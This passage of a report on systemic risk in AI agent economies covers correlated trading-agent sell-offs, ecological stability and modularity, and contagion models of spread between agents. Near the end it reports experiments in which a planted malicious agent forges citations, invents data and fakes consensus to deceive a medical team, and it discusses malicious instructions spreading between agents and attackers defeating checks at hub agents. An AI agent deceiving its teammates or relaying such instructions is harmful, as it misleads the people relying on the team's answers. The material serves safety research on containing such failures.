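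The three measures that worked all break up this timing. For example, one client's agent might start selling after a 12% loss and another's after 18%, so every client keeps some protection but fewer sell on the same day. The strictest trading limit took effect on more than half of all days, which would be a serious restriction in practice. When the three measures were combined, the limit took effect on only 0.7% of days, because the other two had already prevented most of the rushes. The combination did not measurably hurt clients. Their risk-adjusted returns rose slightly in the main runs, but the effect was indistinguishable from zero in 14 tests with other assumptions. Liquidation, however, fell by between 59% and 70% in every test.

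Varying the settings worked best for agents whose rules respond to volatility, since they all see the same volatility. Spreading trades worked best for agents whose rules respond to losses, because it breaks up their large, sudden sales.

Kohli also replayed past crises. Agents with 10% of the market would have deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 with the three measures in place. In 2008 they would have made the low slightly shallower, because they sold early and bought again before prices reached it. Automatic selling rules are evidently most dangerous in a fast crash, when there is no time to buy back.

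### Different models or different rules

People who want to diversify models can point to the factor of 5.7. They worry about events such as a faulty update or a compromised provider, which reach fewer agents when providers are smaller. People who want to desynchronise rules can point to the contrast between 0.2% and 63%. They worry about how agents respond to a real event that all of them see, such as a fall in prices, and try to stop them from making it worse together.

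On this evidence, diversifying models and varying rules address different failures, so they do not compete. Varied selling rules would not correct a misread date. Policymakers who care only about market crashes would achieve little by breaking up a dominant provider, because even ten equal providers would not calm a rush to sell. Kohli suggests that diverse models would at least reduce crowding, in which many agents buy or sell the same few shares. But ten equal providers reduced the price distortions between shares by only 1% to 5%, while making clients' views more individual reduced them by 10% to 15%.

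The same problem could arise outside finance, although this is an inference. Suppose ten thousand purchasing agents, running on a dozen models, all double their orders when a delivery is three days late. If a storm closes a port, suppliers suddenly receive twice their usual orders, mostly for goods that nobody needs yet. Owners could give agents different trigger delays, ranging from two to six days, spread the orders over a week and limit how much agents can order in total. Such variation suits thresholds and timing, where several settings are about equally good. A rule such as "never pay an invoice without an order" should be the same for every agent, because agents with a looser version would be easier to cheat.

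Kohli's results come from a single simulation of one sector, so they need caution. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, so they cannot invent a new strategy or talk one another into a panic. The simulation also has no investors who deliberately trade against the agents, and such investors might calm the market or make it less stable. The model leaves out bonds, currencies and smaller companies, whose prices react more strongly to large sales. The share of savings that agents manage is assumed rather than measured.

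Kohli assumes that each client has a planned share of savings in the stock market and that the agents' views normally shift the portfolio only slightly around it. This matters to the dispute between models and rules because it limits how much shared views can cause a general sell-off. Kohli found the same pattern when agents acted on their views more boldly, but provider diversity might matter more if agents could move all of a client's savings into cash on a model's advice.

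### Risk that more agents cannot dilute

Some researchers argue that risk from shared models cannot be diversified away at all. Ross and colleagues split the variance of agents' average error into two parts:

(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

This is the earlier formula in another form. The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second, ρσ², does not. In the trading test, a single model's error had a variance of 0.021, and averaging even an unlimited number of similar models could not reduce the variance below 0.010.

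Ross and colleagues also had language models trade a single share in a simulated market. When the models had accurate information, adding more of them kept the price closer to the share's true value, so their similar behaviour was an advantage. The researchers then showed every agent eight comments claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. In a market made up only of these agents, the gap between price and true value grew to five to seven times the baseline. Each market contained only one family of models, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture of families would have resisted the comments better. But since models from different providers behaved alike in the first test, Ross and colleagues doubt that adding providers would address the main cause.

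Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar conclusion by mathematics alone. The two economists work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in their own names. In their model, a common shock strikes all agents that share a foundation model with probability p and costs M per agent, while the agents' other losses are independent and average μ. In a large population, the average loss per agent over the worst 5% of cases approaches

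M × p ÷ 0.05 + μ

as long as p is at most 5%. With M = 100, p = 1% and μ = 1, this is 21, compared with an average loss of 2 over all cases. The number of agents does not appear in the formula, so adding more cannot lower the result. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single foundation model before a problem occurs. They chose their numbers for illustration, so their theorems describe how such risks behave but not how large they are.

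"Cannot be diversified away" here means that adding agents does not help if their correlation stays the same. Reducing the correlation does help. Suppose one model runs all the agents and fails on 1% of days. If two models with independent failures each run half the agents, all of them stop on only 0.01% of days, although half of them stop on about 2% of days. If the two models' failures have a correlation of 0.5, all the agents stop on about 0.5% of days, which is still half the rate with one model.

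The benefit of a second provider therefore depends on the type of failure. Two companies are unlikely to release a faulty update on the same night, so such failures should be nearly independent. The tests of models show that errors of judgement are much more alike across providers. This difference probably explains most of the apparent conflict between Kohli's findings and those of Nagaraj and Lee. The common shock in Nagaraj and Lee resembles Kohli's compromised provider, for which smaller providers did help. Most of Kohli's market-wide selling, however, came from rules that agents on every model followed.

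Nagaraj and Lee also show that agents can fail together without sharing any model. Suppose each agent's behaviour is its own independent error, with mean μ, plus a fraction λ of the others' average behaviour. The average harm is then μ/(1 − λ). If agents defer to one another more under pressure, so that λ rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the average harm doubles from 1.25μ to 2.5μ for all of them at once. Designers could instruct agents to rely on others no more in a crisis than they normally do.

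It is unknown whether agents become more deferential under stress. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals. Models instructed to maximise profit copied others more. Agents may therefore be less prone to herding than people, but their owners can make them more prone to it by changing a few lines of their instructions.

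Nagaraj and Lee's other remedy is to divide agents into groups that respond only to their own members. This would bring back compartments, even for agents that share no model and pass no faults to one another. It works fully only if the groups come under stress at different times, and a market-wide crisis would stress them all at once.

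## Whether modules stabilise a network or only fewer links do

Dividing an existing network into modules usually removes some of the links that cross the new boundaries. This lowers the total number of links and raises the share that fall inside modules, and either change could make the network more stable. If the benefit comes only from having fewer links, an agent economy could get it by removing links anywhere, and the boundaries would add nothing. But if the arrangement itself matters, operators could benefit from moving links without reducing their number.

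In 1972, Robert May worked out the conditions under which a large network of species recovers from small disturbances. Ecologists have argued since then about whether modules stabilise such a network or only fewer links do.

### May's criterion

May considered S species whose populations are in balance. A disturbance moves some of them slightly above or below their normal levels. Left alone, each population would return to normal at a rate d, which ecologists call self-regulation. But a species that departs from its normal level also pushes its partners up or down. Any two species interact with probability C, the connectance, and the strength of each effect is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If x lists the departures from normal and M is the table of all the effects, with −d on its diagonal, then

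dx/dt = M x

The network is locally stable if every small disturbance dies away. Chen, Wang and Liu (2023), in *Stability of Ecological Systems*, give the condition for a large network as

σ√(SC) < d

Above this limit, some disturbance will almost certainly grow. The square root appears because each species has about SC partners, whose effects on it are positive as often as negative and so partly cancel.

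Take 1,000 nodes with C = 0.2, σ = 0.08 and d = 1. Each node has about 200 partners, and σ√(SC) is 0.08 × √200, or 1.13, so the network is unstable. Now divide it into k equal modules and move every link that crossed a boundary to a place inside a module. Each module has S/k nodes. Its connectance rises to kC, because the same links now join only about one in k of the possible pairs. The left side of the criterion becomes

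σ√(S/k × kC) = σ√(SC)

The k cancels out, since each node still has 200 partners. The table compares this change with two ways of removing links.

| Change to the network | Nodes per module | Connectance inside | Total links (approx.) | σ√(SC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.20 | 100,000 | 1.13 |
| Four modules, all links moved inside | 250 | 0.80 | 100,000 | 1.13 |
| Four modules, links between them removed | 250 | 0.20 | 25,000 | 0.57 |
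| No modules, three links in four removed at random | 1,000 | 0.05 | 25,000 | 0.57 |

By this criterion, only the number and strength of the links matter. Halving σ would stabilise the network as much as removing three-quarters of the links. This suggests that capping the size of agents' orders could stabilise their network as much as barring them from trading with most of their partners.

Some other arrangements do change the result. Chen and colleagues report that networks are usually less stable when a few nodes have far more links than the rest, and that doubling their measure of this unevenness has the same effect as doubling the number of links. Relieving the busiest agents might therefore stabilise an economy more than dividing it into modules would. Migration can also help. If the same species live in many places and migrate between them at rate q, the limit rises from d to d + q,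 so a q of 0.2 would be enough to stabilise the network in the example. Shared reserves might have a similar effect among agents. But in communities with distinct predators and prey, migration can create instability.

The criterion describes real ecosystems poorly. According to *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, the stability of 116 food webs was unrelated to their number of species, their connectance or the spread of their interaction strengths. Interactions in real ecosystems are not random, and this evidently affects stability a great deal. The calculation is still a useful baseline because it shows what modules do when nothing else about the network changes.

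### Why twelve species are different

May nevertheless thought that modules would help. In a small example, twelve species with a connectance of 0.15 had essentially no chance of being stable, but the same species split into three separate blocks of four, each with a connectance of 0.45, had a 35% chance.

The criterion cannot explain this difference, because SC is 1.8 in both arrangements (12 × 0.15 and 4 × 0.45). The strengths came from an earlier computer study by Gardner and Ashby, in which σ² was 1/3 and d was about 0.55. Both arrangements therefore have a σ√(SC) of 0.77, well above the limit of about 0.55, and a large network with these values would almost certainly be unstable.

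Small networks can be stable by chance. In a large network, so many random effects act at once that their combined strength is almost certain, but a block of four species has only about five effects among its members. Sometimes these all happen to be weak, or form no loop through which a disturbance can reinforce itself. A 35% chance that all three blocks are stable means that each is stable about 70% of the time.

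The example is also disputed. In *Modularity and stability in ecological communities*, Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016) note that other researchers' simulations showed the opposite effect. Dividing a network that would probably be stable anyway into modules can make it less likely to be stable, because every module has to be stable. If a single network has a 5% chance of being unstable, and so does each of ten separate modules, the single network is stable 95% of the time, but all ten modules are stable only 60% of the time.

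Yet most owners would probably prefer the ten modules. If an unstable network or module loses everything, both designs lose 5% on average, but the single network loses everything one time in twenty. The ten modules lose everything about once in ten trillion times if they fail independently. A test that checks only whether the whole network is stable counts the loss of one module the same as the loss of all ten.

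### When effects do not average out to zero

May's model assumes that species help and harm one another equally often. In nature, pairs of species usually have a definite relationship, and *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (2012) extends the model to these cases. The limits below come from applying its criteria, as Chen and colleagues list them, to a network with S = 1,000, C = 0.2 and d = 1. σ sets the typical strength of an effect.

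| Relationship | Effects on the two species | Highest σ at which the network is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey | One positive, one negative | 0.19 |
| Random | Any | 0.071 |
| Competition | Both negative | 0.047 |
| Mutualism | Both positive | 0.006 |

Predators and prey correct each other's departures: more prey feed more predators, which then reduce the prey. In mutualism, departures add up instead of cancelling, so 200 partners push 200 times as hard as one, not about 14 times. The criterion for mutualism is

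σ(S − 1)C√(2/π) < d

In a large network, dividing S by k and multiplying C by k also leaves this almost unchanged. Splitting a network of species that reinforce one another into equal modules, with the same number of links, therefore does almost nothing to stabilise it.

Grilli and colleagues tested the effect of modules while keeping the total number of links the same. They built random communities of 1,000 species with a connectance of 0.2, divided each into two groups and varied the modularity Q. For each setting, they calculated how much self-regulation 50 modular communities needed to be stable and compared it with the amount needed by 50 communities without modules. They set σ to 1 and the average effect to −1, 0 or 1.

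| Average effect | Two equal modules | Two modules of different sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Moderately stabilising | Much smaller benefit, sometimes destabilising |
| Zero | No effect | Destabilising |
| Positive | No effect | Destabilising |

Modules of unequal size do worse because species in the larger module have more partners. If 250 species form one module and 750 the other, with all links inside the modules, each species in the small module has about 80 partners and each in the large one about 240. The average is still 200, but the large module is harder to stabilise than the original network.

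The benefit with negative effects has a less obvious cause. In a random network, some species have more competitors than others by chance, and this variation destabilises the network. Packing the same links into two denser modules reduces the typical variation from about 12.6 competitors to 11. Under the assumptions of Grilli and colleagues, and with no correlation between the two effects in a pair, this lowers the self-regulation that the network needs by only about 9%, from about 28 to 25. The benefit is larger when the effects in a pair are negatively correlated. But when Grilli and colleagues gave their communities a food-web structure, in which larger species eat smaller ones, the benefit was practically negligible.

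Arranging links the wrong way can do far more damage. Suppose the same species compete only with members of the other group, so that each has about 200 rivals. If one group grows a little and the other shrinks, every species in the growing group faces weaker rivals and grows further. Stopping this takes self-regulation of about 200, more than seven times as much as in the random network. An operator who moves links into modules may therefore gain a great deal if the network starts as two groups linked only to each other, but little if it starts as a random mixture.

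Grilli and colleagues also took a network of contacts among members of a high school and assigned strengths to its links. The network was easier to stabilise than a random network with the same effects when the average effect was negative, and harder when it was positive, even though its links were the same in both cases. The links alone are therefore not enough to determine whether their arrangement is stabilising.

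### Which species survive

Stouffer and Bascompte (2011), in *Compartmentalization increases food-web persistence*, judged food webs by how many species survive in the long run rather than by how the webs respond to small disturbances. They found that modules help more species survive, because the boundaries between modules slow the spread of extinctions. The benefit was greater in more complex webs, which May's criterion would predict to be the least stable.

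Thébault and Fontaine (2010), in *Stability of Ecological Communities and the Architecture of Mutualistic and Trophic Networks*, found that this benefit depends on whether the species help each other or one eats the other. They simulated 7,200 networks, some linking plants with their pollinators and others linking plants with the animals that eat them. For each network they recorded persistence, the share of species still alive once the populations had settled, and resilience, how fast the community returned to balance after a disturbance. Modularity lowered the persistence of the pollination networks and raised the resilience of the feeding networks.

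The analysis also separated the effect of modules from the effect of fewer links. In pollination networks, connectance raised persistence with a standardised strength of 0.47. Only 0.07 of this was a direct effect of the extra links, while 0.43 arose because densely connected networks are less modular. A slightly negative effect through another feature of the networks makes up the difference. Persistence therefore depended more on how the links were arranged than on how many there were, whereas most of the influence of connectance on resilience was direct.

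Data from real networks only partly support these results. Thébault and Fontaine compared 34 pollination networks with 23 networks of plants and plant-eaters. The plant-eater networks were more modular, as the model had predicted, but they also had fewer links. The difference in modularity was no longer statistically significant once the researchers compared each network with random ones in which species had similar numbers of partners. Fewer links may therefore explain part of the modular structure seen in nature.

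Thébault and Fontaine suggest that indirect effects between species that share a partner explain the contrast. Two insects that eat the same plant can harm each other without meeting, for example if one supports a larger population of a shared enemy. Two plants that share a pollinator can instead help each other, since each keeps the pollinator alive for the other.

In these simulations, more links made pollination networks more resilient, whereas under the criterion for mutualism, more links should make them less stable. The results probably differ because the models treat population size differently. The random-matrix models assume a balance and assign effects near it, whereas Thébault and Fontaine let populations grow or die out until they reached one. Chen and colleagues name the lack of an underlying population model as the main weakness of the random-matrix approach. The simulations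 therefore deserve more weight on which species survive, and the criterion is more useful for showing how links amplify a departure from balance.

### Calming a network and containing a shock

Much of the dispute arises because researchers have used "stability" for different properties. Local stability means that small disturbances die away, and resilience is how fast they do. Persistence is how many members of the network survive. Containment describes how much of the damage from a large shock in one place reaches the rest of the network.

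Akjouj, Barbier and colleagues (2022), in *Complex Systems in Ecology*, point out that species do not necessarily die out when a community loses local stability, because their numbers may keep fluctuating without any reaching zero. Mougi found that less compartmented food webs were more often locally stable, while the springtail, seaweed and seagrass experiments measured containment. These results can all be correct, because a network can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

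The following example with invented numbers shows how modules can improve containment without making a network any calmer. Two equal groups of agents partly copy each other's changes in activity. On its own, each agent returns to normal at a rate of 1. If the agents in its own group are on average one unit above normal, this pushes it up by w, and the same departure in the other group pushes it up by v. A lasting fault then pushes every agent in group A up by one unit. The average departures a and b in the two groups settle where

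a = 1 + wa + vb

b = wb + va

| | Evenly mixed | Two modules |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of own group (w) | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Influence of other group (v) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Rate at which the slowest disturbance fades | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Departure in group A | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| Departure in group B | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Sum of the two | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The modules do not make the network more stable or reduce the total disturbance. They keep more of the disturbance in group A, where the fault began, and reduce the disturbance in group B by two-thirds. Whether this is an improvement depends on how far from normal an agent can get before it stops working. If the limit is 0.5 units, both groups fail in the mixed network, but only A fails in the modular one. If the limit is 2 units, neither group fails in the mixed network, but A still fails in the modular one.

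If the links between the groups are reduced without adding any inside them, so that w = 0.30 and v = 0.05, group A settles at about 1.44 and group B at about 0.10. Both groups do better than in either of the other designs. Having fewer links reduces the total, and the modules determine how the remainder is divided between the groups. The example doesn't account for anything useful that the removed links carried.

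### Agents that reinforce or compete with one another

Nobody appears to have measured these effects in an agent economy, so applying the ecological results to agents is an inference. A departure from normal could be an unusual number of orders, an unusual price or a rise in errors.

Agents reinforce one another when they copy each other's trades or treat each other's forecasts as evidence. By the criterion for mutualism, such links are dangerous even when each one is weak. Dividing the agents into equal modules would not make a runaway less likely if the modules contained as many links as the undivided network. Preventing a runaway would require fewer or weaker links, though modules could still confine it to one group.

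Reinforcement can also mean that agents need each other's work. A selling agent brings orders to a delivery agent, which helps the seller keep its customers. These two are more like a plant and its pollinator, and the simulations of Thébault and Fontaine suggest that dividing such partners into modules would leave fewer of them in business. The same pair may also spread an error, if the delivery agent copies the seller's optimistic forecast and hires too many vans. It would then make sense to keep the orders flowing and restrict the forecasts.

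Equal modules might make a market where agents compete for business slightly more stable, but it would matter more to avoid two camps whose members compete only with the other camp. If all the sellers on one platform compete mainly with the sellers on another, a small lead could grow until one platform has most of the trade.

Checking agents resemble predators in that more errors lead to more checks, and more checks reduce the errors. Under the criterion, a network can stay stable with much stronger links of this kind than of any other, which supports the argument for treating correction links differently from other links. The comparison assumes that the checker responds quickly. Delays tend to destabilise networks in the models that Chen and colleagues review, and a checker that reports errors late may cause agents to correct a problem that no longer exists.

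### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could measure these effects in a test market by raising one agent's orders by 10% for an hour, recording how every other agent responds, and repeating this with other agents. The responses would show whether the average effect is positive or negative, how much the effects vary, and whether the two effects in a pair tend to have opposite signs. The time that agents take to return to normal would give d. With 1,000 agents and a connectance of 0.2 there are about 200,000 effects, but a sample would be enough because the criteria need only their average, spread and correlation.

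The researchers could then run the same agents in four networks, with either many or few links, arranged either in modules or at random. Existing experiments do not allow this comparison. The teams that Kim and colleagues tested, for example, differed in both the number and the arrangement of their links. Proserpio compared modular and random networks in a seagrass meadow but kept the number of links the same, so the experiment could not show the effect of having fewer links.

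Each network would need to be tested with both a small disturbance and the complete failure of a few agents, since the results may differ. If the two networks with few links recover equally well from small disturbances, and better than the two with many, then stability depends on the number of links rather than on modularity. If the modular networks also lose fewer agents outside the place where a failure began, then modules are worth having for containment even if they don't stabilise the economy.

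The tests should include a market under stress, because the signs of the agents' interactions may change. Rival trading agents compete for the same bargains on an ordinary day but can reinforce one another's selling in a crash, which measurements from a quiet week would not show.

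## How the best amount of connection depends on what spreads

In the ecological models, disturbances from a node's partners add up or cancel. Many failures among agents spread differently. An agent with too many tasks may cope until its queue is full and then pass many of them on at once. A malicious instruction may take over an agent that reads it once, while a doubtful claim may spread only if several agents repeat it. The best number of links between modules therefore depends on what is spreading. For claims that need repeating, a moderately modular network can be the most dangerous.

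### Overload

*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) uses a sandpile model to study overload, with grains of sand standing for load. A grain lands on a random node. When a node holds as many grains as it has links, it topples and sends one grain along each link, which may make some of its neighbours topple too. The next grain lands once the toppling stops. A small share of the moving grains disappears, so the network does not fill up.

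The main simulations used two grids of 2,000 nodes each. Every node had three links inside its own grid and, with probability p, one link to the other grid. Raising p from 0.0005 to 0.075 increased the number of links between the grids from about one to about 150, and cut by 70% the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of a grid.

The reason lies in a delicate balance. A node with three links is equally likely to hold zero, one or two grains, so a new grain topples it one time in three. A toppling node sends out three grains and therefore causes one further toppling on average. Such cascades usually die out early but occasionally run through most of the grid. Links to the other grid tip the balance slightly. If z is the number of links a node has inside its grid, each toppling now causes on average

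1 − p/(z + 1)

further topplings in the same grid. At p = 0.075 this is 0.98. The difference looks tiny, but over a hundred steps it reduces the part of a cascade that never leaves the grid to about 15% of its original strength. The rest of the load goes to the other grid, which usually absorbs it.

Above p = 0.075, the chance of a large cascade rises again. With more links, load sent to the other grid returns more easily, and cascades that start there can cross over too. Each new link also lets both nodes it connects hold one more grain, so there is more load for a cascade to spread.

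The largest cascades across the two grids also grew as p rose, even over the range in which each grid became safer. But when Brummitt and colleagues turned internal links into links between the grids, which leaves total capacity unchanged, these cascades did not grow significantly. Most of the growth therefore came from the added capacity and load. The growth was fairly small, but it means that two owners who each build the number of links that best protects their own grid can make the worst joint failure worse.

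The best amount of connection between the grids, p, also depends on the size of the cascade and on the grid. Small cascades, of up to about 50 nodes, were rarest when the grids had no links between them. When nodes had three internal links in one grid and four in the other, the first grid did best at a p of about 0.05 and the second at about 0.3, so no single p suited both.

These results favour some connection between the grids but give little support to dense connection. At p = 0.075, only about 150 of some 6,150 links cross between the grids, so modularity Q is 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two modules. The sandpile model also leaves out the physics of electricity, so an engineer could not use it to decide where to cut a real grid for controlled islanding.

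If the grains stand for tasks, translation agents with full queues could send their overflow to a second group with spare capacity. A few links between the groups would relieve the first, but many would let a backlog in either group fill the other's queues. As with shared spares, sending overflow works only if the groups are busy at different times. The grains fall at random, whereas a tax deadline may fill every queue in the same hour.

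### Infection by a single contact

An agent that forwards a malicious instruction also keeps it, so a neighbouring module cannot relieve the first one as it could by taking on some of its load. Each additional link between modules only gives the instruction another way to spread.

Suppose every link from an infected module to a healthy one has a 2% chance per hour of passing on the infection. With c links, the chance that it crosses in a given hour is

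1 − 0.98ᶜ

| Links between the modules | Average time until the infection crosses | Chance that it crosses within a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 hours | 38% |
| 5 | 10 hours | 91% |
| 50 | 1.6 hours | nearly 100% |

The numbers are invented, but fewer crossings slow this kind of spread whatever the rate. Nematzadeh, Ferrara and colleagues (2014) likewise note in *Optimal Network Modularity for Information Diffusion* that modules hinder an epidemic by helping to confine it to the community where it began.

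A boundary with few links across it slows an infection but does not stop it. Even with a single link, the infection escapes within a day more than a third of the time, so the boundary's benefit depends on how fast operators clean up the infected module. If they need only two hours, the infection escapes in 4% of cases with one link and 18% with five. Moving the crossing links inside the module, instead of removing them, would make the infection spread faster there and leave operators less time to save any of the module.

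### Adoption that needs several contacts

A purchasing agent may ignore one partner's warning that a supplier is about to fail, but cancel its orders once three partners have repeated it. Researchers call this complex contagion. Modules can help such a warning spread within the group where it started, because agents with most of their partners in that group hear it more often. They also hinder its spread to other groups, whose agents may have too few partners in the first group to be convinced.

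Nematzadeh and colleagues showed that these two effects can make an intermediate degree of modularity best for spreading. Suppose there are two equal modules, A and B, and half of the agents in A already believe a false warning. Every agent has 10 partners and adopts the belief when 3 of them hold it. A share μ of all links crosses between the modules. An agent in A then has 10(1 − μ) partners in its own module, half of whom believe the warning from the start, so the rest of A follows if

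5(1 − μ) ≥ 3, which means μ ≤ 0.4

Once everyone in A believes the warning, an agent in B has 10μ partners who do, so B follows if

10μ ≥ 3, which means μ ≥ 0.3

| Share of links that cross (μ) | Believers an agent in A hears from at first | Believers an agent in B hears from if A fills | Who ends up believing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.5 | 1 | All of A |
| 0.35 | 3.25 | 3.5 | Everyone |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | A does not fill | Only the first believers |

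At μ = 0.5 the network has no modules, and no one has enough of the first believers among their partners to be convinced. For two equal modules Q is 0.5 − μ, so the belief reaches everyone when Q is between 0.1 and 0.2. An operator who slightly divides a thoroughly mixed network would therefore make a cascade possible. Dividing it further would protect B, but A would still be worse off than without modules.

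The example assumes every agent has exactly the average mix of partners. If links were random, some agents would hear from three believers by chance, and with these numbers they would start a cascade that reached both modules even at μ = 0.5. But the effect still occurs with random links when beliefs are harder to spread. Nematzadeh and colleagues simulated about 131,000 agents with 20 partners on average. Each agent adopted when 40% of its partners had, and all the first adopters were in one module.

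- When they made up 10% of the population, adoption hardly spread at any μ.
- When they made up 13%, it could fill the first module but never the second.
- When they made up 17%, it reached everyone, but only at intermediate values of μ.

The researchers calculated that a full cascade needed the fewest first adopters when μ was about 0.22. But once there were enough first adopters to start a cascade in a network without modules, adding more links between modules never prevented a cascade.

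Modularity affects speed in a similar way. In *Network Modularity Controls the Speed of Information Diffusion*, Peng, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2020) used a population of 100,000 with a threshold of 35% and 10% adopting at the start. Adoption reached both modules when μ was at least 0.13 and was fastest at 0.17. With fewer links between modules, the second module started late, and with more, the first module filled slowly. When 20% adopted at the start, adoption was fastest in the network without modules.

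An intermediate μ is also best for spreading across many modules, provided that some modules start with more adopters than others. In *Optimal modularity in complex contagion*, Nematzadeh, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) placed the first adopters at random across 160 modules. Modules that by chance received more of them filled early and helped adoption spread to the rest. When every module received exactly the same number, μ made no difference. This suggests that a false report convincing the same share of agents in every module at once would spread equally far with or without modules.

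### When one contact is sometimes enough

In these models an agent below its threshold never adopts. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, by Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), relaxes this rule. When agents in a ring are each linked to their four nearest neighbours and adopt once two of their contacts have, adoption moves steadily around the ring. If random links across the ring replace half of the short ones, adoption may stall if agents strictly follow the threshold, because few have two contacts who have adopted. But if agents occasionally adopt when only one contact has, adoption can jump across the ring and soon spreads faster than with short links alone. In simulations with 1,000 agents, a chance of about 0.7% per step was enough, and an even smaller chance is enough in larger networks.

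Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, compared random networks with clustered ones, where an agent's partners tend to be partners of one another. They varied the chance that an agent adopts a behaviour below the threshold and the chance that it does so above it. Clustered networks spread the behaviour at least 5% further in at most 22% of the combinations, mainly those where agents almost never adopted below the threshold and almost always did above it. In the other combinations, random networks usually spread it as far or further, because their links reach more agents who have not yet been exposed to it.

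Clustering and modularity are related but separate properties, so these findings don't directly contradict the ones about modules. But they suggest that moderate modularity is especially dangerous only among agents that usually need more than one message before they act. If agents often act on a single message, fewer links between modules should slow the spread.

### How many contacts language models need

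Language model agents can pass on one message after a single contact but wait for more contacts before passing on another. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told a small open model, Mistral 7B, that it was a social media user trying to maximise engagement. They showed it a political post, stated how many of the accounts it followed had supported it, and asked whether it would share the post. They repeated this 200 times for each combination. When one of three accounts had shared a post in favour of gun rights, the model shared it 82% of the time. Under the same condition, it shared two posts about migration and one about defunding the police at most 23% of the time.

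Neither a fixed number nor a fixed proportion of contacts determined when the model shared a post. It shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, but 20–94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Baumann and Starnini could use these answers to predict how far posts would spread among 1,000 agents, but predictions that ignored how many contacts each agent had were often badly wrong.

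Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, used forecasts of the next day's temperature in Boston to test when agents adopt their peers' beliefs. A small Qwen model accepted a plausible forecast once about 3 of 10 expert peers had, but needed more than 9 if the peers were unreliable. Instructions had an even larger effect, since agents described as credulous believed a single peer and agents described as hardened sceptics never accepted the forecast.

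With an instruction between these extremes, the forecasts reached an average of 67% of agents in clustered networks and 43% in random ones. This fits the narrow conditions that Wan and colleagues identified, because the agents rarely believed a claim without support and nearly always believed it with enough support. But the networks had only 30 agents, and both studies used much weaker models than today's. The studies are better evidence that the number of contacts needed for spread varies than of what that number is for any current agent.

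False beliefs were also hard to remove. Banerjee and Moghaddas added agents that never gave up the claim, continuing until every agent believed it, and then gradually withdrew them. The others went on believing because they now confirmed the claim to one another, so cutting off the original source at that point would have been too late. If current agents behave the same way, separating groups late could still protect those the belief has not reached, but someone would have to correct the agents inside the affected group directly.

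### The role of hubs

A few agents with very many partners (hubs) can matter more than the total number of links. In the most unequal network that Passaro and colleagues simulated, the share of agents that had to be planted to overturn an established word ranged from 3% at the hubs to 35% in the least connected positions. Agents there averaged fewer than nine partners, but the best-connected 2.5% had between 36 and 100, so an attacker at the median threshold would need to control roughly all of these hubs. On a second network with more equal connections, position mattered less, and the share ranged from 6% to 15%.

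Passaro and colleagues simulated agents that chose between two words based on the results of their last five encounters. An agent received a reward if its partner chose the same word and a smaller penalty otherwise. They tested eleven pairs of words with response tables from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, QwQ and Phi-4. This setup resembles adoption that needs several contacts, because one encounter fills only a fifth of an agent's memory.

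When the experiment limited each agent to four partners, agents with the QwQ tables took between 1.3 and 12 times as long to agree as they did in a fully connected population, depending on the words. With 16 partners, they never took more than 1.8 times as long. GPT-4o and Phi-4 showed the same general pattern, but Llama often did not. For one pair of words, Llama's agents never agreed when fully connected but always did with four fixed partners.

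Populations with fewer links, though slower to agree, were easier to overturn in five of the eight combinations of model and word type. With Phi-4, a determined minority of randomly placed agents had to make up 26% of a fully connected population to overturn the less popular word, but only 10% of a network in which each agent had four partners. Llama showed the opposite pattern for the more popular word. Removing links can therefore slow the spread of a bad convention but also make it easier for a determined minority to replace a good one. None of these networks was designed with modules, so the experiment does not show whether boundaries between modules would have helped.

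Hubs also matter in the other kinds of spread. In the sandpile model, a node with ten times as many links is a tenth as likely to topple when a grain arrives, but sends out ten times as much load when it does. When a single message can infect an agent, a hub is exposed to more senders and passes the message on to more partners. In the sharing experiment, an agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once 28–34% of them had, and an agent with 152 contacts once 8–12% had. Posts generally needed fewer initial sharers to take over a network with hubs than one with a similar number of links spread more evenly.

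A designer with a limited budget might therefore do better to put strict checks at the few hubs, such as a marketplace's search agent or a firm's router agent, than to guard every boundary. But everyone then depends on those checks, and an attacker who defeats one can act from one of the most connected points in the network.

### One malicious agent in a team of five

Experiments with live language models have mostly used small teams. In *MedSentry*, Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025) tested teams of five GPT-4o agents on 5,000 medical requests written to draw out harmful answers. They then replaced one agent with a malicious one that forged citations, invented data and pretended that other professionals agreed. Another model scored the results against the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

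| How the team worked | Loss of safety score with one malicious agent |
|---|---|
| Agents exchanged messages without a leader | 2.6% |
| Agents worked in layers, with a summary at the end | 3.2% |
| A leader gave the verdict | 6.0% |
| All agents wrote to a shared pool | 8.7% |

These losses are for the first 100 tokens (words or parts of words) of each answer. The shared pool probably did worst because one false post reached everybody at once. More debate made some teams much worse. After three rounds instead of one, the team with a leader lost 17%, while the team without one still lost only 2–3%. The shared pool gained the most from a guard agent, which could bar the offending agent from posting and delete its earlier posts.

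Leaders were more useful in Kim and colleagues' experiments, where team members made honest mistakes, but in *MedSentry* a malicious agent tried to deceive the leader. A team without a leader may be safer against such an agent because four honest agents can outweigh one liar.

However, the scoring may have exaggerated this advantage. The evaluator judged the leader's verdict in one kind of team but the whole exchange in the other, where honest agents had written most of the text. Five agents are also too few to form meaningful modules, so the results apply more to team design than to an entire agent economy.

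### Which agent failures spread in which way

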